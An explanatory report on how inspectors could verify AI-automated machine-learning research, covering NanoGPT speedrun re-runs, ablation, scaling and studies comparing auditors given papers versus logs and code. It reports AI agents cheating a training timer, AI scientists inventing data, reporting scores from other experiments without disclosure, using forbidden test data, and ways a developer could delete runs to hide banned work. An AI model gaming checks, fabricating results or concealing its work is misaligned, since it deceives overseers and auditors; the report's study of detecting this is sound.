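Repeated runs are necessary because luck affects the loss. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026), a study by the AI company Prime Intellect, required a recipe's average loss over eight runs to be below 3.27859, slightly under the target of 3.28. Prime Intellect chose that margin so that a recipe would pass by luck only about once in a thousand attempts, which implies that single runs have a standard deviation of about 0.0013. A recipe whose true average is 3.281, just above the target, would get below 3.28 in about 22% of single runs but would almost never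 pass the eight-run test.

The danger is greater when a developer tries hundreds of variants and reports the best, because the variant with the fastest time is often just the luckiest. When METR had AI agents work on the speedrun, it re-ran every apparent improvement at least 40 times. Two of the older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, had appeared to make progress, but their final code was no faster than the code they started with.

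The inspector also has to control the timer, because a developer under investigation could try to cheat, as agents did in early versions of METR's task. METR responded by moving the timer and the loss calculation into files that the agents could not edit. It also checked that each model was untrained when the timer started, since an agent could otherwise load trained weights and appear to train a model almost instantly.

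### Which change produced the gain?

Researchers call the fourth step ablation, and it matters because a single record often combines several changes. One 2025 record cut the time from 168.7 to 163.9 seconds by adopting the Flash Attention 3 software library, limiting the length of documents and changing how much earlier text the model could attend to. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* estimates that the library alone saved roughly 3 of those 4.8 seconds. An inspector who ran only the complete recipe might credit the contestant with a research advance when most of the gain came from installing someone else's software.

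Removing one change at a time can mislead if the changes depend on each other. Suppose a recipe takes 100 seconds, and two changes each slow it to 101 seconds alone but together cut it to 90. Removing either one from the combined recipe then adds 11 seconds. Adding up the two results would suggest that the changes saved 22 seconds, although they saved only 10. In Prime Intellect's study, Claude Fable 5 found pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together. Another model, Kimi K3, deleted two mechanisms behind its previous record after a later change had made them useless.

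The thorough solution is to test every combination of changes. Five changes have 32 combinations, so running each one eight times takes 256 runs, or about six and a half hours of training at 90 seconds per run. For a model of DeepSeek-V3's size, even one run of each combination would cost about $170 million at the GPU rental price DeepSeek assumed.

### How agents went from copying records to setting them

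*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turned the contest into 19 tasks. In each, an agent received the code for one record and had to reproduce the next. In some cases it also received hints, which ranged from pseudocode to a description like a research paper. Even with detailed hints, the best agents of the time struggled to reproduce the records people had set.

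By 2026 agents were finding improvements themselves, but the ones METR tested made only small gains on the main contest. Starting from a March 2026 record, Claude Opus 4.8 made the code about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, according to METR's re-runs. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of their ideas good enough to accept, but described most of the work as fiddling with settings. The maintainer most liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which the agent found by studying its own timing logs.

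Agents have done better on a separate track, where contestants can change only the optimizer and related settings, and the score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. But when Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, the agents could not improve on the baseline.

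People soon reduced the step count further, and by August someone had submitted a claimed 2,600 steps. Prime Intellect then ran 18 models without internet access, starting from 3,290 steps. Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap to the human record. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method.

Anthropic has long tested its models on a similar task, speeding up the training of a model on ordinary processors. IFP reports that its models now clearly outperform people given the same amount of time. Machine Heart's *Recursive AI Takes Its First Step* gives Anthropic's figure for the speed-up as about 52-fold. This cannot be compared directly with METR's 1.5%, because a speed-up depends on the code an agent starts with. People had already spent nearly two years optimising the speedrun code that METR used, so there was much less left to improve. An inspector who saw only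 the ratio could not tell whether the agent was excellent or the starting code was slow.

### From working code to a violation

A successful re-run shows that a method works, regardless of what is in the developer's logs. Comparing the code with a list of known methods, as in Scher's proposed review of training code, can also show that the method is probably new. But the size of a speedup is a poor guide to how new the method is. METR (2026) classified the contest's first 77 records by where their ideas came from. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adaptations of existing work contributed a further factor of 3, and ideas invented in the contest contributed a factor of only 1.6.

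It is even harder to tell from the code whether a person or an AI made the discovery. Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent, each alongside a person. METR could not tell how closely people had directed the agents or how many failed attempts came first. The agents' contributions, such as finding that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, did not look very different from recent human ones.

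Logs can help with this. Those from Prime Intellect's May experiment show how staff intervened and where the agents got their ideas, which a re-run of the 2,930-step recipe would not reveal. Staff intervened around 100 times, mostly for routine checks, but early on they told the agents to keep improving on each new record instead of stopping once they beat the first target. Claude found one important ingredient of its record, a variant of Muon called Contra-Muon, in a human contestant's public submission, and only because staff had restarted Claude after it stopped working.

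Even full logs can leave the origin of an idea unclear. When METR started agents from a 2024 record, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements", so it was remembering later records instead of discovering anything. GPT-5.5 made changes very similar to those in later records without mentioning where they came from, and METR could not prove that it had remembered them. AI systems that summarise logs also make mistakes. Claude wrongly told Prime Intellect that a rival agent had never repeated its experiments with different seeds. Claude had missed those runs because their file names followed a different pattern.

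Code is also a poor record of how much research went into it, which matters if an agreement bans the research itself. One contestant told METR that a record had taken about 40 hours, mostly reading and experimenting. An AI judge that saw the short code change and the discussion around it estimated about 7 hours. Contestants said most of their time went into ideas that failed, and those leave nothing in the final code.

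Code also doesn't show what its author wanted it for. Jordan writes that many of the choices behind Muon came from an earlier speed contest, in which people trained models to classify small images. Developers later used Muon to train large language models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. An agreement that exempted narrow research, as MIRI's draft does, could have allowed some of the work that led to Muon.

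All of this assumes that the inspector has the code. Speedrun contestants publish theirs to claim a record, but someone doing prohibited research would hide it. The work also needs little equipment. One contestant set 18 records with about $3,000 of computing, working mostly on one chip at a time.

### Would the gain survive at frontier scale?

A re-run on eight chips also doesn't show whether a method matters for frontier AI. The early 2025 record took about 5 × 10^17 operations by the usual rule of thumb (6 × 124 million weights × 0.73 billion tokens). DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took about six million times as many.

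A small test can badly underestimate the methods that Gundlach and colleagues found to help more at larger scales, such as a better balance between model size and training data. Suppose two new methods each make a run on eight chips 2% more efficient, so the test can't distinguish them. With every tenfold increase in compute, the first method's efficiency relative to the old method rises by 7%, while the second's falls by 7%. V3 is about 6.8 such increases above the speedrun, so at its scale the first method's gain would reach 1.02 × 1.07^6.8, or about 1.6-fold, and the second method would need about 1.6 times as much compute as the old one.

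Some of the contest's methods have worked on larger models. Jordan used the October 2024 recipe to train a model with 1.5 billion weights, 12 times the usual size. It matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common sense for $233, while Karpathy's version cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. On the small model, the same recipe was between 3.4 and 3.8 times as fast as the starting code. The cost and speed ratios measure different things, but they suggest that part of the gain may have been lost on the larger model. Karpathy, whom Willison (2026) quotes, also used many speedrun improvements in nanochat, another small training project. With these improvements, nanochat surpassed the original GPT-2's score on a broad set of tests for about $73. OpenAI's training run cost about $43,000 in 2019, though cheaper and faster chips account for part of the difference.

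Other methods probably won't carry over. Jordan expects trouble with methods that impose extra structure on the model, such as a cap on the scores it gives to possible next tokens. The maintainer thought the changes METR's agents made would be less useful for other models. Brunborg's hints might also help a frontier model much less, since a larger model trained on far more text can store more of that text without a table.

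The only sure test is to train a large model with and without the method. MIRI's draft agreement would make a run of V3's size illegal, and inspectors who ran it anyway could end up with a more capable model than the agreement allows anyone to train. They could instead train smaller models with and without the method, at 10^18, 10^20 and 10^22 operations, to see whether the gain grows or shrinks, but they would still have to extrapolate to frontier scale.

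## AI-written papers: an experiment that compared finished work with logs

Running a developer's code can show that a method works, but not how many other methods the developer tried first. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested how much worse an auditor does without that history. They asked an AI auditor to find flaws in the research behind AI-written papers. Given only the paper, the auditor did about as well as chance. Given the logs and code too, it was right 74% of the time. Records also helped a great deal in most later experiments, but in one of them the finished code was enough to expose false results.

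### The systems and their task

Luo and colleagues studied two open-source "AI scientists", Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Given a research question, each can plan a study, write the code, run the experiments and write a paper without human help.

Luo and colleagues invented a puzzle for these systems so that their language models could not have seen the answers online. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, which a hidden rule accepts or rejects. For example, a rule might accept only rows with exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol. The AI scientists had to develop a program that learned the rule from examples. Because the researchers controlled the rules and the data, they could change one thing at a time and see how the systems responded.

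### Four ways to make results look better

A researcher can make a method look good by testing it on easy benchmarks. Luo and colleagues made 20 versions of the puzzle, from easy to extremely hard, gave them meaningless names, shuffled them and asked each system to choose four. The only clue to difficulty was the best previous score on each version. The AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest group when it could see those scores, and 18% when it couldn't. Agent Laboratory mostly chose the first four on the list.

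Data leakage occurs when information from the test set influences training. To detect it, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would score about 80% or 70%, so a higher score would suggest that it had seen the test answers. They found no leakage. But The AI Scientist v2 replaced the data with a smaller or invented dataset in 5 of its 20 runs, and in 3 of those it reported a score of 100%. Its papers sometimes didn't mention the change. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) describes similar behavior in other AI scientists, whose logs show them making up data after a failed run and reporting results as if the run had succeeded.

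Researchers can also report whichever metric makes their method look best. Luo and colleagues gave the two systems a choice of two equally reasonable metrics, one giving extra weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many different colours. They then corrupted the test labels so that one score came out lower. Neither system consistently favoured the higher score. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which metric the instructions listed first. When the shape metric came first, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs, even when its score was the lower of the two.

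Post-hoc selection means running many experiments and reporting the one that happened to do best on the test. The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory both use an automated grader to decide which experiment to take further. Luo and colleagues showed each grader five experiments, ranked the same way by their training, validation and test scores. They then reversed the test scores, so that the worst experiment appeared to have the best test result. After the reversal, The AI Scientist v2's grader picked that experiment in 49% of 200 trials, up from 0%, and Agent Laboratory's picked it in 10%, up from 1%. A grader that ignored the test scores, as it should, would have chosen the same way both times.

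### What the auditor found

For each flaw, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 projects, half of them flawed. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, whether each project had the flaw.

| Flaw | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code added |
|---|---|---|
| Convenient benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Leaked test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
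| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Adding the logs and code to the paper raised the share of flawed projects the auditor caught from 47.0% to 78.3%, and lowered the share of sound projects it wrongly flagged from 44.3% to 30.0%. That is a big improvement, but a flag would still be weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 2.6, up from 1.06. If only 5% of projects were flawed, a flag based on the paper alone would barely change the probability that a project was flawed, and a flag based on the paper, logs and code would raise it to 12%.

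The experiment also can't show how much the logs alone helped, because the auditor always received them together with the code, which is also a product. Accuracy rose most for leaked test data, which an auditor can often find by reading the code that splits the data. Luo and colleagues think the logs were especially useful for the other flaws, but they did not test this.

The poor result for papers alone may be partly due to how the test was built. Leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the real projects, so the researchers inserted these flaws by hand. For leakage, they edited the code and then changed the logs to match. If they left the papers unchanged, the papers would have contained no sign of the leakage.

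In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in simulated customer-support runs that left the agent's final reply unchanged, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. A model that read only the customer's request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching fault-free runs just as often. When told to check every step, the same model flagged all 200 faults and none of 100 clean runs, but it caught only 18% of the false promises that Mohammadi had added to the replies themselves.

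### Why the best of 20 runs looks like an advance

Post-hoc selection can be invisible in a paper even if every number in the paper is true. Suppose an existing method answers 70% of questions correctly. An AI agent tries 20 variations, none of them any better, and tests each on 1,000 questions. Luck alone spreads the scores around 70% with a standard deviation of:

√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 1.45 percentage points

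If luck affects each run independently, the best of the 20 will score about 1.87 standard deviations above the true value on average, or 72.7%. The agent writes a paper about that variation and discards the other 19, so readers see a gain of 2.7 points.

The gain looks statistically significant, because a single run of an equally good method would reach 72.4% only 5% of the time. But with 20 runs, the chance that at least one reaches 72.4% is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. An auditor with a complete log would see that the scores cluster around 70% and, because there were 20 runs, would want a score of at least 74.1% before taking the gain seriously.

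Rerunning the winning code might not reveal the problem, because it should score 72.7% again with the same questions and random seed. Testing it on 10,000 new questions would be better. The score would probably fall to within a point of 70%, which would show that the gain was luck. The lower score would not reveal the 19 other attempts, however, since someone who ran a single experiment could also have been lucky. Under a ban on research, those attempts matter more than the false gain because they are part of the prohibited work.

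An incomplete log has the same weakness as the paper. *ProbeAudit* (2026), which examines how AI scientists choose their experiments, points out that a log that records only the winning experiment can't show whether the choice was justified or lucky. It recommends that the system declare its candidate experiments and budget before seeing any results.

### Later tests with better auditors

Newer AI auditors do much better when they have good records. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI research system that saves every action in an organised history. The researchers took 50 claims from one of the system's reports, altered 25 to exaggerate the results, and asked an auditor based on GPT-5.6-Sol to find the altered ones. The auditor's F1 score, which reaches 1 only if it finds every error and raises no false alarms, was 0.965 with the history and 0.268 with the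 report alone. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67.

The organisation of the records also mattered. Auditors did worse with the records of two other research systems. In one case, only three of six auditors noticed that a report had inflated a figure from 44.3% to 58.7%, because the summary they needed pointed to another file for the true value instead of stating it. A developer could therefore fully meet a recordkeeping duty and still leave inspectors with logs that are hard to use.

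Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour to find planted errors in an AI-written paper. Four had the paper and the code, and only 1 of their 21 findings matched a planted error. The other four also had the research history and an AI agent to search it, and 14 of their 33 findings matched. Because both groups had the code, this experiment comes closer than Luo and colleagues' to showing what logs add. But the groups were tiny, and the AI agent may explain much of the difference.

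The history also helped with a real problem. An audit agent found that the research system had downloaded test data it was not supposed to use, and identified the round of work in which this happened. Queen and colleagues restored the project to an earlier state and repeated the later rounds with stricter controls.

Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *RIDAR*, audited the full histories of 300 research runs by recent agents and found integrity violations in 299 of them. On a separate set of 60 runs, their auditor found 83% of the violations that human experts had marked. That fell to 54% when they replaced one of the auditor's two models with a weaker one, so the value of a log depends heavily on how capable the auditor is. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FARS*, published 166 AI-written papers with their code, logs and raw results. Human reviewers with access to all of this flagged integrity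 problems in 39 of the 140 papers they examined. Neither study included auditors who saw only the finished work, so they don't show how many of these problems could be found only with the logs.

### False scores that the code exposed

The best evidence for relying on products comes from *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026). They collected 75 papers by five AI systems on practical computing problems, such as reducing the cost of moving data between cloud services. For the tasks with repeatable scores, they could check the score in each paper without logs, by running the submitted code through the official scoring program and comparing the results.

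Only 5 of 12 papers by The AI Scientist v2 passed. In four of the seven failures, the system reported a score from a different experiment than the one whose code it submitted. One paper gave a score of 25.39, but its code scored 22.79 when run. Meng and colleagues then found the higher number in a saved summary of the system's other experiments, which showed where it came from.

A mismatch can also have an innocent cause. Another system, AutoResearchClaw, passed the check just as rarely, but its failures came from missing files, a modified scoring program and random variation. The check also can't detect the selection in the example of 20 runs, where the agent submits the winning code with the score it received.

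An auditor can sometimes find problems just by reading the code. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists who assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals credited some AI reviewers with finding data leakage and a computational bias this way. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, argue that auditors should both read and run code, because a program can reproduce a paper's numbers with a different method from the one the paper describes. But they could not check 92 of 188 AI-generated projects, mostly because datasets or trained models were unavailable. AI auditors can also take shortcuts. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) cites a benchmark in which agents that lacked the materials to reproduce a result sometimes copied the number from the paper.

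### From faulty research to banned research

These experiments all test whether research is sound, but a treaty inspector would ask whether it was allowed. A paper can be flawless or misleading whether or not the work it reports was banned. Under MIRI's draft treaty, a paper about a new way to train frontier models would be strong evidence of a violation even if its authors had chosen easy benchmarks. If only automated research were banned, the paper might not show whether an AI had done the work.

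The logs in Luo and colleagues' study were also better than an inspector could expect, because the AI systems produced them automatically and nobody had tried to hide anything. Luo and colleagues warn that their method may not work against deliberate misuse or flaws that never appear in the logs. They changed some logs to match the flaws they had planted, and a developer could do the same to conceal a violation. For instance, a developer could delete 19 of the 20 runs in the example, leaving what looks like an honest record of one successful experiment.

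The deleted runs would still have used computing time, though. If the log shows only one run but the chips did enough work for 20, an inspector with independent records of chip use could tell that runs were missing. This check would work in a monitored data centre, but not for experiments on hidden chips.
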